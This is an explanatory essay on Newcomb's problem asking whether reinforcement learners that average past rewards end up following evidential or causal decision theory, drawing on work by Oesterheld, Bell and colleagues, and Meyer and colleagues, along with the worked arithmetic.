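# Does learning from past action-outcome frequencies make an agent an evidential decider?

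## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and a learner that keeps averages

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Its two best-known rules, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), recommend the same choice in almost every ordinary decision. They differ in a small set of puzzles where an action is a sign of something good but doesn't help cause it. The most famous of these is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published at the end of that decade.

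A much simpler rule, to repeat whatever has worked, comes from animal psychology. Many artificial agents that learn from rewards use a version of it. They record how much reward followed each action and favour the action with the highest average. In Newcomb's problem such an agent seems likely to choose as EDT recommends, because people who do so usually get far more money. Whether it does depends on exactly what it averages and on how the predictor works.

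### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and it keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier a predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, there is $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If the predictor expected two-boxing, the opaque box is empty. The agent knows all of this except the forecast itself. Writing K for the $1,000 and M for the $1,000,000, the payoffs are:

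| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The predictor is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being whose prediction is almost certainly correct. The puzzle does not require such high accuracy, and later writers often set r at 0.9.

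*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists some conditions that most presentations leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the forecast, and the agent has ample time to think after that point, so this thinking cannot affect what the opaque box holds. Utility is proportional to money. The agent cares only about this one episode and has no interest in building a reputation that would help it in later forecasts.

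### The evidential calculation

EDT is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. In symbols, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U | a] = Σ U(o) · P(o | a),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action. For the two boxes this gives

E[U | one-box] = r · M + (1 − r) · 0 = rM

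E[U | two-box] = (1 − r) · (M + K) + r · K = (1 − r)M + K.

At r = 0.9 the figures are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever rM > (1 − r)M + K, which rearranges to

r > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

So a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but not by much. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, the predictor's accuracy r would have to exceed 0.55. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, although the evidential value is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. Neal doubts this and expects that many people would still take only the opaque box.

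An outside observer could estimate r from the frequencies in past episodes. The agent, however, needs the probability that the forecast is right given everything it knows, including its own training, its current leanings and whatever it has heard about the predictor's methods. An agent that thinks it is unusual might doubt that the general frequency applies to it. The short calculation above works because the two numbers are equal by stipulation in the standard problem.

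### The causal calculation

CDT is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility, counting only what the action causes. This expected utility is often written E[U | do(a)], using notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, explains that "do" means that something outside the causal model sets the action to a. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives the full method. A causal model has an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from the variables that cause it. Computing the effect of an action means deleting the action's equation and substituting the chosen value for the action in the remaining equations, which otherwise stay the same.

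Sjölander's running example is a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. E[U | smoking] averages over the people who actually smoke, who carry the gene more often than others. E[U | do(smoking)] averages over the whole population in an imagined world where everyone smokes. Nobody's genes are different in that world, so smoking changes the average only through what it causes.

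In Newcomb's problem the agent's state of mind at the time of the examination plays the part of the gene: it lies behind both the forecast and the choice. Setting the choice from outside cuts its tie to that earlier state, and the forecast stays as it was. Let f be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then

E[U | do(one-box)] = fM

E[U | do(two-box)] = f(M + K) + (1 − f)K = fM + K.

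Two-boxing is better by K = $1,000 for all values of f and r. The payoff table shows this without probabilities, because the lower entry in each column is $1,000 more than the upper one.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out an argument that defenders of CDT give for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend saw the boxes filled and can signal which choice would pay you more. The friend will signal to take both, whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you know this advice before you receive it, defenders of CDT conclude that you should act on it even without the signal.

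One-boxers answer by pointing to the track record: people who took one box nearly always left with a million, and most of those who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers usually reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers got the million because the box was already full, and they passed up a further thousand by leaving the other box.

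Philosophers have not settled this. Neal sides with CDT and holds that two-boxing is right in any version of the problem that someone could build today. He makes an exception for a predictor that works by simulating the agent's thoughts. In that case, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the box to be full or empty, so one-boxing is right under CDT too.

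The track record matters here because some agents have nothing else to base a decision on. A human two-boxer, by contrast, can explain it away when a human one-boxer cites it as an argument.

### The frequency learner

The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the idea of learning from results its classic form in his law of effect, which he drew from experiments on animals (*Animal Intelligence*, 1911). According to this law, when an animal has made several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction" become more likely when the situation recurs, and those accompanied or followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

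The wording refers to which events follow which. Thorndike illustrates this with four boxes in which a cat can turn a button to open a door and reach food. The door opens after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, depending on the box. The cat would learn fastest in the one-second box and almost certainly never learn in the five-hundred-second box. Turning the button causes the door to open in all four boxes and only the delay differs, so close succession in time drives the learning.

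A frequency learner is an artificial agent built on the same principle. It faces the same situation repeatedly, each time choosing one of a few actions and receiving a numerical reward. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, with each action corresponding to a lever. In Newcomb's problem, the two actions are one-boxing and two-boxing. Each round has a new forecast and newly filled boxes, and the reward is the money the learner collects.

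For each action a the learner stores an action value Q(a), its current estimate of the reward that follows a. The simplest estimate is the plain average:

Q(a) = (total reward from the rounds in which the learner took a) ÷ (number of those rounds).

It need not store the whole history to keep this up to date. When the learner takes a for the nth time and receives reward R, it applies

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + (1/n) · [R − old Q(a)].

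The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learner corrects a fraction 1/n of it. Suppose it has one-boxed three times and found $1,000,000, nothing and $1,000,000. Its action value for one-boxing is about $666,667. On the fourth occasion it finds another million. The error is about $333,333, a quarter of that is about $83,333, and the new value is $750,000, which is indeed three million divided by four. The value for two-boxing does not move, because the learner did not two-box. (Some designers use a fixed fraction instead of 1/n, so that recent rewards weigh more than old ones.)

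A learner also needs a way to choose actions from its averages. Always taking the greedy action, the one with the highest current value, is risky. If both values start at zero and the learner happens to two-box in round one and gets $1,000, two-boxing has the higher value. Every later round of two-boxing pays at least $1,000, so its average never drops to zero and the learner never tries one-boxing. To avoid this, the learner needs some exploratory moves, which are actions taken at random to gather data.

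Two remedies are standard, and Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use both in their analysis of learners facing problems like Newcomb's. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. (Another common convention draws the exploratory move from all the actions, the greedy one included. With two actions and ε = 0.1 that makes the greedy action's share 0.95 instead of 0.9.)

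A softmax learner has no fixed exploration rate. It makes better-valued actions likelier in a graded way:

probability of a = exp(Q(a)/β) ÷ Σ exp(Q(b)/β),

where the sum runs over all the actions b, and β, the "temperature", controls how much a difference in value matters. Take the action values $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. At a temperature of 400,000 the learner one-boxes with probability 0.88. At 100,000 it two-boxes only about once in 3,000 rounds. Bell and colleagues usually let ε or β shrink towards zero as learning goes on, so that the learner explores less and less and in the end nearly always takes the action it values most.

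Neal's conditions for the puzzle probably require that nobody face the boxes twice. This prevents an agent from one-boxing now so that predictors will expect it to one-box later. Repetition doesn't give a bandit learner of this kind that reason to one-box, because it compares only its estimates of each action's reward in a single round and gives no weight to future rounds.

### Policy and realised action

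Both selection rules end with a random draw, so what people ordinarily call "the choice" splits into two things, the policy and the realised action. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the learner picks its actions. With two actions, a single number p, the probability of one-boxing, describes it. The realised action is the one the learner takes after the draw.

Consider an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 and a higher average reward for one-boxing, so that its policy is to take one box with probability p = 0.9. It takes one box in round 39 and, by chance, both boxes in round 40. If one-boxing still had the higher average after round 39, the policy was the same in both rounds and only the actions differed. The learner includes the reward from round 40 in its average for two-boxing, but does not record the probability of 0.9.

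Philosophers have mostly been able to ignore randomised choice, because an ordinary participant has no particular reason to toss a coin over the boxes, and Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who does. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated. It would be ruinous for a frequency learner, because forbidding it to randomise would stop it exploring. But if the learner does randomise, "the predictor forecast its choice" could mean that the predictor forecast either the realised action or only the probabilities behind it. Bell and colleagues connect these two meanings to an older distinction in decision theory between a decision and the act it selects, treating the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

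### Which theory do its choices fit?

In Newcomb's problem, a frequency learner stores only two averages and two counts. None of these numbers represents the predictor, the forecast or the contents of the opaque box. The learner has no causal model in which to delete an equation and no beliefs to condition on an action. Its behaviour may still match what causal or evidential decision theory recommends.

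Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argued that such a learner matches EDT, essentially because the average reward after an action tends towards the expected reward given that action. An earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), is consistent with this. Basic learning algorithms faced Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma and learned to act by ordinary expected utility. The experimenters listed causal decision theory as something still to try.

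Bell and colleagues model a predictor that knows the learner's action probabilities but not which action will be drawn. Against this predictor, two-boxing is the only policy a learner can settle on if it keeps exploring, keeps its value estimates accurate and becomes greedy over time. This failure partly motivated newer designs, such as the agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), whose test problems include Newcomb-like bandits.

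So the same kind of learner, with the same averages, appears in the literature both as an evidential one-boxer and as a two-boxer. Both descriptions have some intuitive appeal. The average after one-boxing looks like an estimate of E[U | a]. But an action picked by a random draw looks much like an action set from outside, which is what "do" means. Which of the two formulas, if either, do the learner's averages estimate?

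## Why past averages converge on evidential values

The learner's averages estimate the evidential value, E[U | a], if four conditions hold. Oesterheld (2018) calls this result "trivial to prove" but writes it down because people are often surprised to hear EDT described as doing what has worked well in the past. He also notes that anyone who wants to build a particular decision theory into an artificial agent has to know what the ordinary learning rules do in Newcomb-like problems.

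Oesterheld starts from the worry that no test could decide between decision theories, because nobody can observe what an agent would have received had it chosen differently. We can still run a learning rule, which uses only the agent's actual choices and the rewards that followed, and see what it ends up learning.

### The conditions and the proof

Whenever the learner takes a given action, the reward must come from the same probability distribution, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In Newcomb's problem, this means that the payoffs stay fixed and the forecast matches the action taken with the same probability r in every round, even when the learner is exploring.

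The learner must also keep trying every action indefinitely, because an average over a few rounds may be badly wrong. A constant exploration rate ensures this, but a shrinking rate does so only if it shrinks slowly. With ε = 1/t in round t, a learner makes about 14 exploratory moves on average in its first million rounds, and the total keeps growing without limit. With ε = 1/t², it makes fewer than two on average however long it runs, so one unlucky result could make it avoid an action permanently.

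The other two conditions concern how the learner records rewards. First, it must observe the reward it receives, since otherwise someone would have to substitute an estimate. Second, it must assign rewards to the same kind of thing it chooses. It records each reward under the action it actually took, then uses those records to select an action rather than, say, a whole policy.

Each time the learner takes an action a, the reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, whose mean is E[R | a], the expected reward given the action. The learner never stops trying a, so by the law of large numbers the average of these rewards, Q(a), converges to E[R | a]. The same is true of every other action, so eventually the action with the highest average is the one with the highest E[R | a]. Where reward measures utility, this is the action EDT chooses.

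Under independence, the learner doesn't need to choose its actions at random for its averages to converge on evidential values. It one-boxes more often after one-boxing has gone well, but given the action it takes, earlier results carry no further information about the reward.

Suppose r = 0.9 and the learner has taken each action 1,000 times, with exactly 900 correct forecasts for each. One-boxing paid $1 million in 900 rounds and nothing in 100, for a total of $900 million, or $900,000 a round. Two-boxing paid $1,000 in 900 rounds and $1,001,000 in 100, for a total of $101 million, or $101,000 a round. EDT computes the same two averages from r, M and K, but the learner did not need to estimate r.

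The opaque box was full in 1,000 of those 2,000 rounds, so f = 0.5, and the causal formula gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. The averages are far from these values because each average covers only the rounds in which the agent made that choice, and the box was full in nine-tenths of the one-boxing rounds and one-tenth of the two-boxing rounds.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes two imaginary experiments. In the first, the experimenter controls for the prediction, varies the act, and observes that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. In the second, the experimenter leaves the prediction uncontrolled and observes a higher average return for one-boxing, which establishes a correlation but no causal relationship. The frequency learner is in effect running the second experiment on itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*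 (2023) similarly states that a record of decisions and the utilities that followed is enough to apply EDT, whereas CDT requires data from interventions.

The averages settle faster when the predictor is more accurate. At r = 0.9, the reward in a single round has a standard deviation of $300,000, whichever action the learner takes. After ten tries of an action, the typical error in its average is about $95,000, which is small compared with the $799,000 gap between the two actions' evidential values. At r = 0.51, EDT still recommends one-boxing, by $510,000 to $491,000, but the standard deviation is about $500,000. The learner then needs about 5,500 tries of each action before the gap is twice its standard error. With ε = 0.1, the less favoured action is taken in only a tenth of the rounds, so this requires around 55,000 rounds.

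The learner also doesn't need to know whether the predictor's general success rate applies to it, because its averages come from its own rounds and already reflect anything that makes it unusually easy or hard to predict. The predictor may even be better at predicting one action than the other. If it is right with probability r₁ when the learner one-boxes and r₂ when it two-boxes, the averages tend to r₁M and (1 − r₂)M + K. One-boxing has the higher average whenever r₁ + r₂ exceeds 1 + K/M = 1.001.

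The verdict doesn't depend on keeping simple averages. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves that agents with limited computing power also learn to one-box if they keep testing hypotheses about what to do and follow those whose recommended actions earn the predicted rewards.

### When today's choice affects tomorrow's boxes

Without independence, one-boxing would no longer be a sign of evidential reasoning. Suppose the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice. An agent that follows CDT and cares about its total winnings then has a causal reason to one-box. Leaving the transparent box costs it $1,000 today and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box tomorrow. Even if it valued tomorrow's money at one per cent of today's, it would be giving up $1,000 for the equivalent of $10,000. It would take both boxes only in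 the final round.

Human one-boxers often have something like this in mind. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Wolfgang Schwarz recalls that few of the one-boxers among his undergraduates followed EDT. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the opaque box likely to contain a million, which is a claim about what a commitment causes. Many of them agreed that the same reasoning supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that case, because an agent that can see what the boxes contain learns nothing about their contents from its own choice.

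Philosophers who imagine repeated play usually stipulate that the agents have no such motives. In Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, two agents face the boxes once a month for many months, but each always believes that the decision is a one-off and remembers nothing of earlier rounds. A frequency learner also gives no weight to future rounds, but it can't forget earlier ones, because it learns only from its record of them.

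Independence still allows earlier rounds to influence tomorrow's forecast through tomorrow's action. A learner that has done well by one-boxing will probably one-box again, and an accurate predictor will expect it to. Independence rules out any further influence, so for a given action tomorrow, what the learner did today can't make a full box more likely.

The predictor that copies the previous choice breaks this rule and would mislead a frequency learner. If the learner one-boxes with a fixed probability p in every round, the opaque box is full with probability p whatever the learner does today, so its average payoffs tend to pM for one-boxing and pM + K for two-boxing. Two-boxing therefore looks better by $1,000, although always one-boxing would earn a thousand times as much as always two-boxing.

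### A simulation with repair robots

Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes existing learning algorithms in his 2019 paper on approval-directed agents. He listed as preliminary work on this question the 2018 note, the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* and, more tentatively, an evolutionary model by Albert and Heiner.

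Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, who ran the experiment, imagined two leaks at an undersea oil field and two robots that cannot communicate. Each robot either repairs a leak or leaves it alone. A robot that repairs alone suffers major damage, and if neither repairs, the result is a large spill. One robot's payoffs are:

| | Partner repairs | Partner doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | −2,000 | −4,000 |
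| No repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

Leaving the leak is better by 1,000 in both columns, so it corresponds to two-boxing, and repairing corresponds to one-boxing. With two such robots this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The philosopher David Lewis had argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to two coupled Newcomb's problems, and Meyer and colleagues used this to rewrite the robots' task. Their formulas for expected utility treat the partner's predicted choice as matching the robot's own with a fixed probability. Writing r for that probability,

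E[U | repair] = r · (−2,000) + (1 − r) · (−4,000) = −4,000 + 2,000r

E[U | no repair] = r · (−3,000) + (1 − r) · (−1,000) = −1,000 − 2,000r.

The two expected values are equal when 4,000r = 3,000, or r = 0.75. Above that accuracy, EDT recommends repairing. The general threshold for the two boxes, 1/2 + K/(2M), gives the same answer. The bonus for not repairing is K = 1,000, and a repairing partner is worth M = 2,000 to the robot, so the threshold is 1/2 + 1,000/4,000 = 0.75.

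Two learners faced this task. One kept plain averages. The other used SARSA, a standard algorithm that adds to each reward a discounted estimate of what the next action will bring:

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + α · [R + γQ(a′) − old Q(a)],

where a′ is the next action, the learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The extra term hardly affects the comparison between actions, because it adds practically the same amount on average whichever action the learner has just taken. Both learners explored with ε = 0.1. A third agent calculated the expected utilities directly, and two more, one that always repaired and one that never did, served as baselines. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, and Meyer and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

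SARSA settled on not repairing when the accuracy was close to zero and on repairing when it was very high. Around 0.75, it chose at random. Plain averaging behaved the same way and matched the expected-utility calculation even more closely, probably because a plain average changes less with each new result, while SARSA with a constant learning rate keeps shifting with its latest few results.

The most telling detail is the prediction accuracy at which the switch occurred. A learner that tracked the causal values would leave the leak alone at every accuracy. A learner that responded only to the predictions being better than chance would switch at 0.5. With Newcomb's usual payoffs, that is too close to EDT's threshold of 0.5005 to tell the two apart, but with the robots' payoffs the thresholds are easy to distinguish.

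Meyer and colleagues also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma in its ordinary form, in which the partner's probability of repairing did not depend on the robot's choice. Learners that received only their own payoff learned not to repair. Learners that received the sum of both robots' payoffs learned to repair, as expected, since each repair raises the total by 1,000, from −6,000 with none to −5,000 with one and −4,000 with two. Evidential and causal values favour the same action in these runs because the robot's action is not evidence of what its partner does. Learners that received only their own payoff learned to repair only when the two robots' choices were correlated. The experimenters built that correlation into the simulation, so their result confirms the arithmetic but leaves open whether any real predictor would produce such a correlation.

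### "Why ain'cha rich?"

None of this makes one-boxing the rational choice. Citing the learner's record in favour of one-boxing repeats an old taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells considers two ways of turning the taunt into an argument. The simpler argument is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that rational agents maximise expected return. Wells objects that "expected return" here just means evidential expected value, so the argument assumes what the causal theorist denies. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT, and supposedly the best explanation is that EDT gives the more rational advice.

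Wells rejects this explanation with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets a million. Green, who doesn't, takes both and nearly always gets a thousand. Blue is rich because of eye color, and loses a thousand dollars a month by leaving the second box. Newcomb's predictor might work in much the same way, by scanning brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. People with that property would often get a chance at the million and others seldom would, so the difference in wealth would reflect unequal opportunities.

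One-boxers can answer that nobody chooses an eye colour. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) grants that someone could devise a dilemma to reward any silly rule, even picking options in alphabetical order. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision it expects, regardless of how the agent reaches it. Agents may not choose their decision procedure, but it is much harder to maintain that they don't choose their actions. This is a fair reply to the charge that the problem punishes rationality, but it doesn't answer the causal theorist's main point that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses.

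Neal's 2026 defence of two-boxing approaches that point through a case like the smoking gene, except that the cause is a lesion and smoking itself is harmless. A non-smoker could taunt a smoker with cancer: "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can reply that the lesion caused the cancer and that the non-smoker has given up a pleasure for nothing. Neal finds this reply convincing and tries to extend it to Newcomb's problem. He imagines a predictor that sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and relies on how often people in each category take one box. Someone from a mostly two-boxing category would then probably find an empty box, but one-boxing would not have filled it, just as abstaining would not have removed the smoker's lesion. One-boxers who think that a choice should count as evidence about its own background will not accept the analogy so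 easily.

Wells also directs the taunt at EDT, using a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will buy and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the remaining cases, another coin toss decides whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

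Assume the predictor is always right. If the light is on, buying is a sure sign of the cheque and so of a $3,000 gain, while taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and has an expected value of $2,667. If the light is off, buying has an expected value of about −$3,667, while taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. So an evidential agent that looks will buy either way and lose $2,000 on average. It foresees this, so it pays the $2,000 fee and takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A causal agent never buys or pays the fee, and makes $1,000 on average.

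Greene does want success to decide between theories, but also declines to side with EDT. People who follow EDT tend to end up poor when both boxes are transparent, so their advantage in the standard Newcomb problem does not generalise.

Oesterheld (2019) points out that causal and evidential decision theorists agree on what to expect once an agent has acted. A two-boxer who has just asked for both boxes must believe that the opaque one is probably empty. Both sides would therefore predict the same averages for a frequency learner, and they disagree only about whether a rational agent should be guided by those averages.

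A difference in wealth between one-boxers and two-boxers does not always lead the learner to one-box. In Bluecomb, if the learner has blue eyes and the observer judges eye colour correctly nine times in ten, the opaque box is full in nine-tenths of the learner's rounds whichever action it takes. Its averages therefore tend to $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both. With green eyes, they tend to $100,000 and $101,000. It learns to take both boxes in either case, unless it learns from a record that mixes blue-eyed one-boxers with green-eyed two-boxers. EDT also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb to anyone who knows their own eye colour. A defender of CDT who builds such a learner should expect it to choose correctly in Bluecomb and to make what they would call a mistake in Newcomb's problem.

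## Predictors that read the action and predictors that read the probabilities

Oesterheld's proof requires the reward after a given action to come from the same distribution in every round. This holds if the predictor matches the realised action with a fixed probability r, but not if it knows only the learner's probabilities, because the chance of a full box then changes as the learner learns. Bell and colleagues work out which behaviours frequency learners can settle on when facing the second kind of predictor, and in Newcomb's problem the only one is two-boxing.

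### Rewards that depend on the policy

The motivating example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both. On careful days the car has fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys, and careful driving looks better in its records. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take much longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. The other drivers respond to the cars' general habits, whatever a particular car does that day. Human drivers have in fact bullied timid self-driving cars in this way.

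Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state, the action and chance. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process by letting both depend on the policy as well. Newcomb's problem has only one state, so the reward for action a under policy π is R(a, π). They define this reward even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what two-boxing would pay an agent that always one-boxes.

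An action-reading predictor doesn't require the extra argument, because the chance of a full box depends only on the action taken. An ordinary MDP can therefore describe the problem. The MDP leaves out the fact that the predictor filled the box before the choice, but a frequency learner doesn't use that fact.

### The 10-and-5 example

For a policy-reading predictor, Bell and colleagues use small payoffs. A full opaque box holds 10, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box is full with probability p, the learner's own probability of one-boxing. The expected rewards are

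one-boxing: 10p

two-boxing: 10p + 5

and the average over all rounds is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Expected reward for one-boxing | Expected reward for two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row two-boxing is better by 5, yet the last column rises with p, so one-boxing every time is the best policy. The learner's action values let it compare only the two figures within a row. Suppose it is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and currently prefers one-boxing. Once its averages reflect this policy, they are 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it switches to two-boxing. Now p is 0.1, the opaque box is usually empty, and the averages drift towards 1 and 6. Its income has fallen from 9.5 to 5.5 a round, but two-boxing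 still has the higher value, so it does not switch back.

One-boxing has the higher average payoff only if the predictor's accuracies for one-boxing and two-boxing, r₁ and r₂, add up to more than 1 + K/M. A policy-reading predictor fills the box with the same probability, g, whichever action the learner draws. For any fixed policy, r₁ is therefore g and r₂ is 1 − g. These add up to 1, so better prediction would not give one-boxing the higher average.

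Such a predictor can still have a good record. Neal imagines that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart predicts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second. It is right 80 per cent of the time, among one-boxers and two-boxers alike. But before making the draw, someone who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can infer that the box is full. She can then be certain that the prediction will be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes.

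### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. The term comes from ratificationism, the doctrine in decision theory that, roughly, once an agent takes for granted that it has made a decision, no other act should look better to it than the one it decided on. Philosophers still debate whether rationality requires this. In the 10-and-5 example, any policy with p above zero sometimes one-boxes although two-boxing would pay 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

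Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided that two conditions hold. First, the learner must become greedy in the limit, meaning that its chance of taking an action clearly below the highest-valued one goes to zero. Second, its action values must be accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy converges, the values converge to the true expected rewards under the limiting policy.

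The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner settled on one-boxing with probability 0.3. Under that policy, the true expected reward is 3 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing, so the learner's value for two-boxing would eventually exceed its value for one-boxing by at least 2.5 and stay that far ahead. A learner that becomes greedy would then one-box with a probability that tends to zero, which contradicts its settling on 0.3. The same argument works for any policy that sometimes takes an inferior action, because the gap between the learner's values is eventually at least half of the true gap, and the learner stops taking that action in the limit.

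The second condition is fairly easy to meet. Plain averages meet it, and so do SARSA and the similar algorithm Q-learning if their learning rates shrink suitably. This holds as long as the learner tries every action infinitely often and a small change in the policy changes the rewards only slightly. A constant learning rate such as 0.1 doesn't meet the condition, because chance results keep changing the values.

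In the 10-and-5 example, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at every p, so a softmax learner with accurate values and temperature β one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + exp(5/β)). Lowering the temperature makes the learner act on those values more consistently, but it then earns less. At a temperature of 5 it one-boxes 27 per cent of the time and earns about 6.3 a round. At a temperature of 1 it one-boxes less than 1 per cent of the time and earns 5.03.

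The theorem requires the learner to keep trying both actions. If it stops trying one, its estimate of that action's value may stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that a weaker property still holds: all the actions that the limiting policy takes with positive probability must have the same expected reward. A policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement trivially, so permanent one-boxing is possible. Suppose a learner two-boxes once, finds the opaque box empty and gets 5. It then one-boxes, gets 10 and stops exploring. From then on the box is always full and the learner's average for one-boxing stays at 10. Two-boxing would now yield 15, but the learner's estimate for it is still 5. The learner ends up with the best policy because this estimate is wrong.

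Even this isn't always possible. In another of their examples, the first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards include a penalty of 100(q − 1/2)², where q is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy has q = 0.505 and an average reward of about 0.5 a round. A learner that becomes greedy can't settle on this policy, whether or not it keeps exploring, because the policy mixes two actions with unequal rewards. If the learner keeps exploring and does settle on a policy, it ends up always taking the first action, with a reward of −24 a round.

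Other problems have several ratifiable policies. In one such problem, two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. If the learner's partner draws from the same policy as the learner, three policies are ratifiable: always choosing A, always choosing B (which earns half as much), and choosing A with probability 1/3. In symmetric games of this kind, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

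### Is a two-boxing learner causal?

A learner that ends up two-boxing looks like a follower of CDT. However, EDT can recommend two-boxing here as well. The online post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* considers an agent that knows the probabilities with which it will act. Its action depends on nothing except those probabilities and a random draw, and nothing that happened before the draw is correlated with it. Once such an agent knows p, learning which action it took tells it nothing further about the forecast. With a box that is full with probability p,

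E[U | one-box, p] = E[U | do(one-box), p] = pM

E[U | two-box, p] = E[U | do(two-box), p] = pM + K.

Conditioning on the action gives the same expected rewards as setting it from outside, and both theories recommend two-boxing. While p stays fixed, the learner's averages still converge to the expected reward given each action, which now equals the causal expectation.

The post describes its argument as a version of the "tickle defence" of EDT, which holds that an agent that knows itself well enough already has whatever evidence its action could provide, so EDT and CDT agree. The post also covers agents that are only nearly certain of their own policy, for whom the gap between the two theories shrinks along with the uncertainty. With a million dollars in the box, the uncertainty has to be very small for the theories to agree. Suppose an agent thinks its p is equally likely to be 0.48 or 0.52.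 The probability of a full box is 0.5008 if it one-boxes and 0.4992 if it two-boxes. That difference is worth $1,600, which is more than the $1,000 in the transparent box, so EDT recommends one-boxing. If the two candidates are 0.49 and 0.51, the difference is worth only $400 and EDT recommends two-boxing.

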